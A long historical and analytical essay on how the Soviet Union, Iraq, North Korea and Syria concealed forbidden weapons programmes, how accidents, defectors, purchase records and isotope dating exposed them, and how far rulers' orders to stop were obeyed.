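Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of knowledge inside the programme:

1. A recruit took a job in ordinary-sounding research, such as how a bacterium causes disease. Nobody mentioned weapons.
2. Officials told the better scientists that their work would help defend the country against an aggressive American programme.
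3. A smaller group learned that the work was offensive, and received an overview of some of the projects.
4. A few learned about particular weapons and some of the connections between them.

Scientists signed a secrecy pledge at every level. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides describe three levels instead of four: an "open legend" of civilian work, a "closed legend" of defensive work, and the truth. The two accounts agree on the order of the stories and differ mainly in whether the people who knew the truth formed one group or two.

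Few people officially knew what the programme was for. At Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff (about 0.7%) had the top clearance. If the same share had held across the programme's 65,000 people, fewer than 500 would have officially known its purpose. The true number was probably higher, since scientists at the army's own institutes seem to have been better informed, but even a rough figure helps explain how such a big programme could last. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% if 500 people know and above 99% if 65,000 do.

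The defensive story at the second level was clever because defensive research is legal and uses many of the same microbes and the same kind of sealed rooms. Nothing a scientist saw at his own bench would contradict the story.

It is unclear how many staff believed the cover story. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later remarked that only someone young and naive could have failed to see what the work was for. Newcomers noticed the heavy security at neighbouring buildings and drew their own conclusions. Alibek recalls that the recruiter who interviewed him as a student spoke of biological defence, and that he assumed this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care. Others were shocked to learn the truth, and one scientist vomited within minutes of hearing it. The secrecy system therefore probably left many people with a correct guess but no proof. This still helped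 the KGB, because a defector with only a guess could describe little beyond his own corridor.

Accounts also differ on whether scientists knew about the treaty. According to Leitenberg's slides, those at military institutes did, while Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them. Yet Alibek remembers a KGB officer at Omutninsk telling him in 1975 that the Soviet Union had signed the treaty and that the Americans were lying about keeping it. Alibek was an army officer posted to Biopreparat, which may explain the difference.

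### Closed towns, watchers and censors

Many of the scientists lived in remote closed towns that did not appear on maps. Institutes had post office box numbers instead of addresses. When Alibek graduated, his letter of assignment gave only a box number, and he had to ask the officer who handed it over where he was going. Two KGB departments inside each institute controlled its documents and all its communications, and KGB officers watched the staff constantly. Only a few of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad.

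The government also paid well. Top scientists had access to special shops and holiday resorts, and Alibek earned as much as a Soviet minister. Smithson found that many scientists objected to the work in private but felt they could not leave without extreme consequences.

A scientist who objected to the programme had nobody to tell. Since 1922 a state censorship office had reviewed everything newspapers and broadcasters put out, and it had staff inside the Ministry of Defence, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. The parliament approved whatever the Communist Party put before it. A scientist who went to court would have come before the programme's own judges. Nor could a person who only suspected something take the suspicion to a reporter, who in a freer country might have found others with pieces of the same story.

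Censorship also kept people from learning that there was anything to object to. When *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the BWC had come into force, it left out the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy existing stocks.

### Factories on standby

Because an arsenal is easier to find than a plan to make one, the programme included what Soviet planners called mobilisation plants, which made legal products in peacetime and could switch to weapons on orders from Moscow. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight, which together could produce agents on an enormous scale within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Until then, the plants needed to hold little forbidden material. The Soviet Union also used them to exploit a gap in the treaty, which does not mention spare factory capacity.

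Besides the standby plants, Smithson reports, some Biopreparat and military sites produced agents continuously and kept filled weapons ready. Politburo papers confirm that stocks existed, since Soviet leaders were discussing from 1986 how to get rid of them. The standby plants reduced how much the army had to hide, but an inspector with access to the right military bunker would still have found something.

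### How far Alibek can be trusted

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Alibek, and parts of his account are disputed. The best-known dispute is over missiles. Alibek says that at a meeting at army headquarters in early 1988, the commander of the Fifteenth Directorate asked him to help three staff officers plan the arming of the SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile, with biological agents. He also says that by the 1970s the Soviet Union could already deliver such agents with smaller intercontinental missiles. Smithson repeats the SS-18 claim as fact, but Leitenberg told Congress that he had found no evidence of a biological warhead on any intercontinental missile. According to Leitenberg's slides, Alibek did not mention such a warhead when American officials debriefed him, and US intelligence does not believe that one existed. Work on an SS-18 version had begun in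 the 1970s, but it stalled and was never completed.

The meeting may well have taken place, since planners often discuss weapons that nobody builds. The claim about the earlier missiles is harder to defend. The question of missiles affects whom the programme threatened, because the bombers that Leitenberg does accept could reach Europe and China but only Alaska in the United States.

American agencies also concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could or did produce. Western visitors to one of the standby plants later found that it had very large capacity, which supports his claims about potential production but not about actual output.

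The programme's secrecy may explain some of the errors. Alibek ran research and production, and until the 1988 meeting he had never met anyone from the staff group that armed missiles and bombers. He knew of a few military and agricultural facilities only indirectly, and nobody told him which ones the KGB ran. He also had a stake in the subject, since by the time his book appeared he was working for an American research company and had proposed biodefence research to Congress. However, Smithson and Leitenberg heard much the same from other insiders about the cover stories, the levels of access and the role of the KGB. Alibek seems to be reliable on Biopreparat but not on missiles.

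### What secrecy cost the programme

New scientists found it odd that they were not allowed to talk to colleagues in the next laboratory. The rule protected the secret but slowed the work, because researchers solve many of their problems in casual conversation and some of what they know never gets into written protocols.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy, together with rigid central planning, shortages and political interference, led Soviet scientists to concentrate on following "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results (discussed in Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). The stockpile gives her some support, because according to Leitenberg it still consisted of the older, unmodified strains in 1990, almost two decades after the decision to apply genetic engineering to weapons. But his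 slides also describe newer agents as tested and ready by then, so the programme may have been slow rather than a failure. Soviet biology also started far behind, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to secrecy.

Secrecy also protected bad behaviour inside the programme. Domaradskij recalled that in 1984 a scientist took a sample of a dangerous strain from a military institute to his new job at Biopreparat, to use for a doctorate. Laboratory tests proved where it had come from, but senior officials covered the matter up. If they had punished him openly, more people would have learned what the two institutes were doing.

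The most harmful effect of the secrecy may have been that hardly anyone could ask what the weapons were for. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet Union built a massive research and production system while its means of delivery remained weak. He suspects a procurement programme that had run out of control, with policy in the hands of one army directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission and two or three party officials. An outside committee might have noticed the mismatch between production and delivery. Secrecy kept out domestic critics as well as foreign spies, and it made the ruler depend on the programme's managers for whatever he knew about it.

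### Which of these methods need an autocracy

Most of these methods of concealment do not require an autocracy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, nearly twice Smithson's figure for the Soviet programme. It too had closed towns, and letters to its main laboratory at Los Alamos went to a post office box in Santa Fe. Its Chicago branch operated under the name Metallurgical Laboratory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so strictly that most workers did not know what they were making.

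Democratic institutions in the United States also accepted secrecy about the atomic bomb project. Editors voluntarily kept quiet about atomic research when the government's censorship office asked them to. Congress paid for the project, but the War Department told only a few congressional leaders what it was. When Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, began asking about one of the sites, the Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did.

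But the Manhattan Project was secret for three years of a war that most Americans supported, and their government announced it in August 1945. The Soviet Union hid its programme for nearly two decades of peace, in breach of a treaty. American editors and senators who would keep quiet when asked during a war might not do so for that long in peacetime, especially if they thought the work illegal. Scientists could also leave the American project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat quit Los Alamos in late 1944 for reasons of conscience and went home to Britain, although he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues.

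America's biological weapons programme is a closer comparison in subject, and it ran for more than twenty years in peacetime. Vogel describes how scientists who advised the military at Fort Detrick, the programme's main laboratory, helped keep dissent among their fellow biologists in check, so scientists can face pressure to keep quiet in democracies too. Yet the Defense Department published so much about its biological weapons that Soviet designers could copy from it, and by 1969 a member of Congress was publicly campaigning against them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the American programme broke no treaty and its managers had less to hide.

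Any government can set up a front company, use code names and tell each employee as little as possible. The Soviet Union could also block every route by which people who knew or guessed about the programme might expose it, which a democracy could not easily do for long. It controlled who left the country and what every newspaper printed, and it chose the judges. Iraq under Saddam Hussein needed fewer institutions to keep people silent. In 1991 the head of its biological research made her scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done.

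State ownership of industry also made the cover more convincing. A Soviet drug factory had no shareholders to ask why so little of its work led to products it could sell, and no private competitors to wonder how it survived. An autocracy with private companies and a stock market would have to deceive more people or pay them to keep quiet.

The Soviet biological programme also kept its secrets from its main rival better than the Manhattan Project did. Klaus Fuchs and other sympathisers inside the Manhattan Project passed its designs to Moscow before the first bomb exploded. No senior insider from the Soviet programme reached the West until 1989, and outsiders knew very little before then, according to the Arms Control Association. Some of this difference was luck, since Moscow had found idealists willing to spy without pay. But Fuchs could meet his Soviet contact on a street in Santa Fe, while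 a scientist in a closed Siberian town had no such opportunity to meet a Western agent.

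## How secret programmes are found out

The Soviet biological weapons programme was revealed by an accident and then by defectors, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Inspectors did work in Iraq, North Korea and Syria, and all three governments tried to deceive them. Purchase records, chemical analysis and the fall of a government exposed their secret programmes.

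In most of these cases, intelligence analysts were fairly sure of the violation years before anyone could prove it to a sceptic, so the delay in detection depends a good deal on which date one uses.

### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Compound 19, a military microbiology site, stood at one end of the affected area. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to describe how the news reached the West about six months later. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and a Soviet émigré told the CIA that 40 to 60 people had died. The CIA thought a weapons accident was possible but saw too little evidence to accuse Moscow of storing a biological agent illegally. In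 early 1980 the Frankfurt paper reported an explosion and a thousand deaths, a far less accurate figure than the émigré's.

American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. In March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, concluded that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". The DIA also had four Soviet informants. The most important, according to Smithson, was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The symptoms they described did not fit anthrax caught from food or through the skin.

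The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. This cover story was plausible because anthrax was common among animals in the region and livestock had died that spring. Local officials had put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and had confiscated and burned it at checkpoints. A district epidemiologist gave hospital doctors the meat explanation about ten days after the accident, so some of the people treating the victims may have believed it.

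The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he was sceptical. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, but the standard estimate was that inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days, so the analysts supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten contaminated meat. Meselson pointed out that their reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him distrust the sources, most of them second-hand. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that later investigations, some involving Meselson, failed to substantiate.

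In 1988 Soviet physicians presented 96 cases of anthrax in the United States, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson called the Soviet explanation that the anthrax came from meat "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about the disease, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA still thought the Soviet account was a fabrication. Among other things, it was not persuaded that most victims were men because the head of the household always got the largest portion of meat.

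Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief there in 1979, and by then he had said publicly that the KGB admitted a military cause. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from other sources. The team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. Three people on the list turned out not to have had anthrax, and the autopsy notes added one unidentified man. This left 66 deaths, and 11 survivors brought the total to 77 cases.

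The team then worked out where people had been when they were infected. It knew where 66 of the 77 patients, some of whom survived, had lived and worked. It placed 60 of these 66 in a strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Of the 60, 55 lived or worked in the strip. The other five lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime army reserve classes at a base beside Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April.

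Weather records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle also died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. If exposure happened on that date, one victim fell ill 43 days later. Earlier experiments on monkeys had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks, so a single release explained all the deaths without any tainted meat.

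Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. They showed where the spores came from and when they escaped, but not what Compound 19 was doing with them. The BWC allows work on vaccines, so the size of the release mattered. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram escaped, which a small defensive laboratory could have lost. In 1986, the DIA had estimated up to 10 kg. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Smithson gives a figure of about 100 grams. The estimates vary so widely partly because nobody knows how many people a very low dose would infect.

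Insiders did more to establish what the compound was for. Alibek said it produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and others from the programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. American analysts had therefore been right about the source within a year of the accident, though wrong about the contaminated meat. Proof came only after the Soviet state had collapsed, 13 to 15 years after the accident.

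### Pasechnik and Alibek

Compound 19 belonged to the army, so even a perfect investigation of Sverdlovsk would have revealed little about Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the organisation. In October 1989 he travelled to France on business, contacted the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He was one of the few weapons scientists whom the KGB trusted to go abroad.

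Pasechnik told British and American officials that Biopreparat's civilian business was a front for a network of weapons institutes. Its scientists were using genetic engineering to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and his own institute had worked on ways to spread microbes from cruise missiles. According to Smithson, he also indicated that Soviet plans might have included releasing agents covertly in foreign cities, so that Moscow could deny responsibility. Western governments had suspected an illegal programme for a decade, but his account reportedly implied one about ten times as large as they had thought. By March 1990 Britain and the United States were confident enough to confront Moscow in private.

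Pasechnik knew his own institute well but knew much less about the rest of the programme. Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, had overseen nearly all of Biopreparat. He could also describe what the weapons were for, because in 1989 he and the general in charge of the army's biological directorate had updated a list that matched agents to targets. On that list, smallpox and plague were for distant strategic targets, diseases that would mostly incapacitate people were for troops and supply services behind the front, and anthrax and Marburg virus were for both.

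Outsiders could check parts of Alibek's story. He had worked at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet government moved anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident. An American team visited the plant in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. Wampler and Blanton put its capacity at an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. According to Leitenberg, further defections in 1992 helped show that biological weapons work was continuing after Yeltsin had promised to end it.

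Pasechnik defected 18 years after the Soviet leaders approved the programme's expansion and 14 and a half years after the treaty came into force.

### Growth media in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons programme. Resolution 687 created a Special Commission, whose inspectors could visit any site and demand any document, and kept sanctions in place until Iraq complied. Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons, but a few months later it admitted to some military biological research, which it called defensive.

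Inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main plant for producing biological agents, as early as 1991. Iraqi officials told them that it made animal feed. Much of the equipment would have suited that purpose, so visiting the site did not disprove the claim.

By 1994 some of the inspectors were investigating Iraq's purchases. Growing bacteria by the tonne requires large amounts of growth media, the nutrients in which they multiply. Following a lead from Israeli intelligence, the Commission asked foreign suppliers for their sales records and learned that Iraq had bought about 39 tons of media, most of it in 1988. Smithson reports that the cover story was that the health ministry's facilities would use it.

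Hospitals use growth media to identify infections, but all of Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year in total. At that rate, 39 tons would have lasted almost two centuries, and the powder keeps for only a few years. Much of the powder also came in drums of 25 kg or more, while hospitals buy small containers because opened media spoil.

The inspectors could account for only about 22 tons. Iraqi officials said the rest had gone to provincial stores, where rioters destroyed it after the war. They produced records to support this, but the inspectors suspected the records were forged. In April 1995 the Commission told the Security Council that it could not accept this explanation and that Iraq had probably used the material to make biological agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria make, but said it had never put them into weapons.

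On 7 August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government's fear of what he might tell the inspectors probably mattered more than what he told them. Within weeks Iraq admitted filling about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding the evidence and led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents.

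In 2002 Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, cited Kamel's defection as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do. He had a point about the weapons, but five weeks before Kamel left, inspectors had used invoices to get Iraq to admit making the agents.

Smithson concludes that the Iraqi case refutes the common view that inspections for biological weapons cannot work. The case at least shows that inspections can work when a defeated country has to admit inspectors everywhere and cannot sell its oil freely until they are satisfied. Even then, the inspectors needed more than four years to get an admission from Iraq. A country that had not just lost a war would be unlikely to accept such terms.

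### Plutonium in North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. The treaty required an inspection agreement, which North Korea put off until 1992. That May it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN system. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

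IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear complex with small cloths to pick up traces. Laboratories can tell from such samples when someone separated the plutonium. One form of it, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

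2^(t/14.3) − 1

This comes to 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples contained plutonium of several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea had handed over, although the two should have matched if they came from one batch.

The inspectors knew within months that North Korea's declaration was false. By then, about three years had passed since the first undeclared separation of plutonium. But they could not tell how much plutonium was missing, because traces from a small batch look much like traces from a large one. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed, so that it could better estimate the amount, but North Korea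 refused.

North Korea was one of the most closed countries in the world, and no defector is known to have contributed to this finding. Its officials seem to have underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from a few specks of dust. Silencing witnesses could not suppress this evidence, because it came from the rate at which plutonium decays. But the inspectors could get their samples only because North Korea had let them into the building.

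### Syria's hidden chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad joined to ward off air strikes (Associated Press, 2026). His government declared 26 locations related to chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. All the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 were also destroyed.

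OPCW staff found problems with Syria's declaration almost immediately. From 2014 on they identified 26 issues, and by May 2026 they had settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found Assad's government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, so it must have kept or made sarin after promising to give it up. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, but Syria ignored the deadline.

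Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government agreed to cooperate with the OPCW. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations beyond the original 26 may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. By March 2026 its inspectors had visited 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and received 34 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

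That May, a team visiting undeclared sites found hidden munitions. Abdulghany reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the team found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with sarin ingredients and the stabiliser hexamine, which had already linked Assad's forces to earlier attacks. A Syrian statement relayed by Fenix Insight lists 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, or 79 in all. According to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, a UN official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta.

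At the same meeting, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame before it had investigated properly. The finds fit gaps in Assad's declaration that the OPCW had been reporting for ten years before Syria's new rulers took power, although those rulers do have an interest in making Assad look as bad as possible.

In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

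A change of government can also put evidence at risk. In August 2025 experts from the old programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, which might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place, but inspectors could not visit safely until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The government opened an investigation. If the government's account is right, the new rulers wanted to cooperate but did not fully control their bases.

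### Intelligence errors in both directions

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons, because their effects were slow and unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. It expected political considerations to "weigh very heavily" against Moscow using them first. Smithson says this analysis informed President Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons, but calls it "far off the mark".

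That criticism seems too harsh for 1969, when senior Soviet officers did doubt the weapons. The CIA underestimated the existing effort, but its larger mistake was to assume that those doubts would last. By 1971 a few well-placed scientists and officers had persuaded the leadership, and outsiders had no way to notice.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite error, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of 2003 an American-led search found no stockpiles. Saddam had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991, but his officials had kept such poor records that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed them.

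In 1995, inspectors compared what Iraq had bought with what it could account for, and correctly inferred a weapons programme from the gap. The same method contributed to the mistake in 2002, when there were still gaps and many analysts again inferred weapons. The comparison can show that a declaration is incomplete, but not whether the government hid the missing material, such as growth media, or secretly destroyed it.

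Analysts also trusted the wrong defector. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and later admitted he had made this up. Kamel had told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, which was essentially true, but few people believed him. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they visited more than 400 sites in under four months and found no stockpiles, but many officials in Washington concluded that Iraq was hiding them well.

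In each case the analysts started from something roughly true. Soviet generals did have doubts in 1969, and Iraq did have biological weapons in January 1991. Without good new information, the analysts assumed that little had changed. Outsiders can miss a closed state's compliance as well as its violations.

### The cases compared

The delays in the table run from the date on which the obligation took effect, except where it says otherwise.

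| Case | Agreement | Inspection rights | Route to discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: Sverdlovsk | BWC, in force 1975 | None | Accident | 5 years to the DIA's assessment; 17 to Yeltsin's admission; nearly 20 to the published study |
| Soviet Union: Biopreparat | BWC, in force 1975 | None | Defection | 14½ years to Pasechnik; about 17½ to Alibek |
| Iraq: biological weapons | Resolution 687, 1991 | Any site and any document | Suppliers' records, then Kamel's defection | A little over 4 years |
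| North Korea: plutonium | NPT, joined 1985; inspection agreement, 1992 | Declared sites; others on request, which North Korea refused | Chemical analysis | Under 1 year from the inspection agreement; nearly 7 from joining the NPT |
| Syria: chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force for Syria from October 2013 | Wide on paper, limited in practice by war and obstruction | Gaps in the declaration, a sarin attack, then the fall of the regime | About 1 year to the first doubts; 4 to the finding on sarin; 12½ to the hidden munitions |

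Where inspectors had rights, they or their colleagues established within about four years that the government had lied. Without inspections, the other parties to the BWC waited more than 14 years for a knowledgeable insider to come forward. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of inspections, because the three inspected states were much weaker than the Soviet Union and could not refuse as easily. It also rests on only five rows.

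Inspectors mostly compared a government's statements with evidence it did not control, such as a foreign company's invoices or the age of a plutonium sample. They seldom found the forbidden weapons themselves. Even false declarations are therefore useful, because inspectors can use the figures a government has to give to catch it out. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked this advantage because it did not require Moscow to declare anything.

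Witnesses mattered in every case except perhaps North Korea's. They included the Soviet physician, Pasechnik, Alibek, Kamel and the former Syrian weapons experts. The most knowledgeable spoke only after leaving the country or after the regime had fallen, so repression seems to have delayed their testimony rather than prevented it. This partly supports the argument that autocrats are better at cheating because they can silence insiders. But silencing insiders could not stop suppliers from exposing Iraq's purchases or hide the traces on North Korea's equipment. Insiders' claims also need checking against physical evidence, as Curveball's false claims showed.

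The table contains only cheats who were caught, which makes discovery look more likely and faster than it is. Suppose many governments start secret programmes in the same year, and each programme has a 4% chance of discovery every year. After 20 years, outsiders will have found about 56% of them, with an average delay of about nine years. If all the programmes continued until someone found them, the average delay would be 25 years. A historian who studied only the known cases at the 20-year mark would underestimate the delay by nearly two-thirds and could not count the 44% still hidden.

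## Whether a ruler's order to stop is carried out

A ruler who wants to end a secret programme has some of the same problems as a foreign inspector. He cannot look inside every laboratory himself, and most of what he hears about the work comes from people whose careers depend on it. Those who consider autocrats reliable partners assume that these problems do not matter because subordinates will obey. Between 1986 and 2003, the leaders of the Soviet Union, Russia, Iraq and Libya each decided to give up some or all of their forbidden weapons, with very different results.

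### What Gorbachev knew

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Much of the evidence of what he knew comes from Vitaly Katayev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence department until 1991 and kept more than 10,000 pages of its papers. The journalist David Hoffman published several of these papers in English in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

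The Politburo was already discussing the biological weapons in November 1986. Negotiators were making progress on a chemical weapons ban, which would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. According to Leitenberg, the proposal was to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the programme. The leadership allowed 18 months, but the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The army eventually destroyed stocks and removed the machines that filled the bomblets. Gorbachev's subordinates therefore carried out this decision, but years late, and it had never required them to stop developing new weapons.

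Gorbachev may also have approved a large expansion. In December 1987 Alibek read a secret plan for the five years to 1990, which he says bore Gorbachev's signature. As Alibek and Handelman describe it, the plan included a virus factory costing 300 million roubles, a new military plant near Kirov and a 630-litre reactor for growing smallpox virus at Vector. Spending would pass $1 billion by the end of the decade.

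Smithson dates Gorbachev's approval of the plan to the winter of 1987, but she draws on Alibek, who does not say when Gorbachev signed. Soviet five-year plans ran on a fixed cycle, and this one would have covered 1986 to 1990, so he may have signed it in his first year, when the ministries were putting thick plans in front of him. The present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, whom Zilinskas quotes, mentions a governing decree of 1985, which would fit the earlier date. If Gorbachev signed in 1987, he paid for new weapons after the Politburo had begun discussing how to destroy the old ones, which is much harder to excuse as inexperience.

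Hoffman says Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to Western leaders. The two statements are compatible because Gorbachev's denials began only in spring 1990.

### What his officials told him

On 27 July 1989 a Politburo commission got its estimate of the biological weapons programme's value from the man who ran it, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat. He told the commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011) reproduces Katayev's notes, which record the comparative costs Kalinin gave as $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological.

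The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, also kept other ministries from raising awkward questions. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 officials a draft resolution on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way, and exchanging some information with the United States. Yazov replied on 10 January that there had been no accident at the military site, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, still complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" anything on the subject.

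On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested in private about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gorbachev asked Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, for an explanation, and Zaikov sent him a memorandum the next day. Zaikov acknowledged that by 1985 the military had 12 biological agents and the means to use them. He also gave a selective history of the programme and repeated the story that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman concludes from the memorandum that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners.

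Zaikov's memorandum could have misled Gorbachev about the programme's size and purpose, but hardly about its existence. Yet on 8 June Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". When James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the subject in March 1991, Gorbachev suggested that it might all be fantasy.

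His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave Baker a fuller answer in August 1990, using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. According to the text, headed *Biological weapons*, he was to say "We have no biological weapons" and that the leadership had examined the matter, taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to comply with the treaty. The Soviet government was thus offering its power to command its own officials as a reason to trust it. Alibek writes that scientists at Vector successfully tested a new smallpox weapon that December.

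### The decree of May 1990

Alibek says Gorbachev signed an order to stop. After Pasechnik defected, Alibek thought Biopreparat could survive only by turning to medicines and defensive research. He and a colleague drafted a four-paragraph decree that began by ordering an end to Biopreparat's work on offensive weapons. Kalinin telephoned Gorbachev's office daily for several weeks. Each time, an assistant said that dozens of papers arrived every day and that he did not know how to get Gorbachev to look at this one.

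The decree came back on 5 May with a paragraph that Alibek had not written, under which Biopreparat had to keep all its facilities ready "for further manufacture and development". Alibek asked Kalinin's aide Vladimir Davydov whether he had added it, but Davydov did not answer. Kalinin was pleased with the decree and said that with it "everyone gets to do what he wants to do".

Alibek ordered the plant at Stepnogorsk to destroy its explosive test chamber. The director asked whether Alibek had been drinking, and acted only after Alibek threatened to dismiss him. Vector's director converted some large buildings to civilian use but went ahead with a new one for growing dangerous viruses, because he would have lost the army's money if he had stopped weapons work altogether. Meanwhile, Davydov authorised railway wagons for mobile production plants. Headquarters never sent the decree to the institute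 directors, who had heard about it but could not act without instructions.

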